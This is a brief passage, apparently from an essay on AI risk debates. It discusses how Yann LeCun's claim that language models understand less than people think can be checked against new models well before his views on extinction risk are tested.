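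LeCun has also tied his reputation to the technical claim that language models understand far less than people think. Colleagues can check this claim against what new models do, so their opinion of him may change long before anyone knows whether he was right about extinction.
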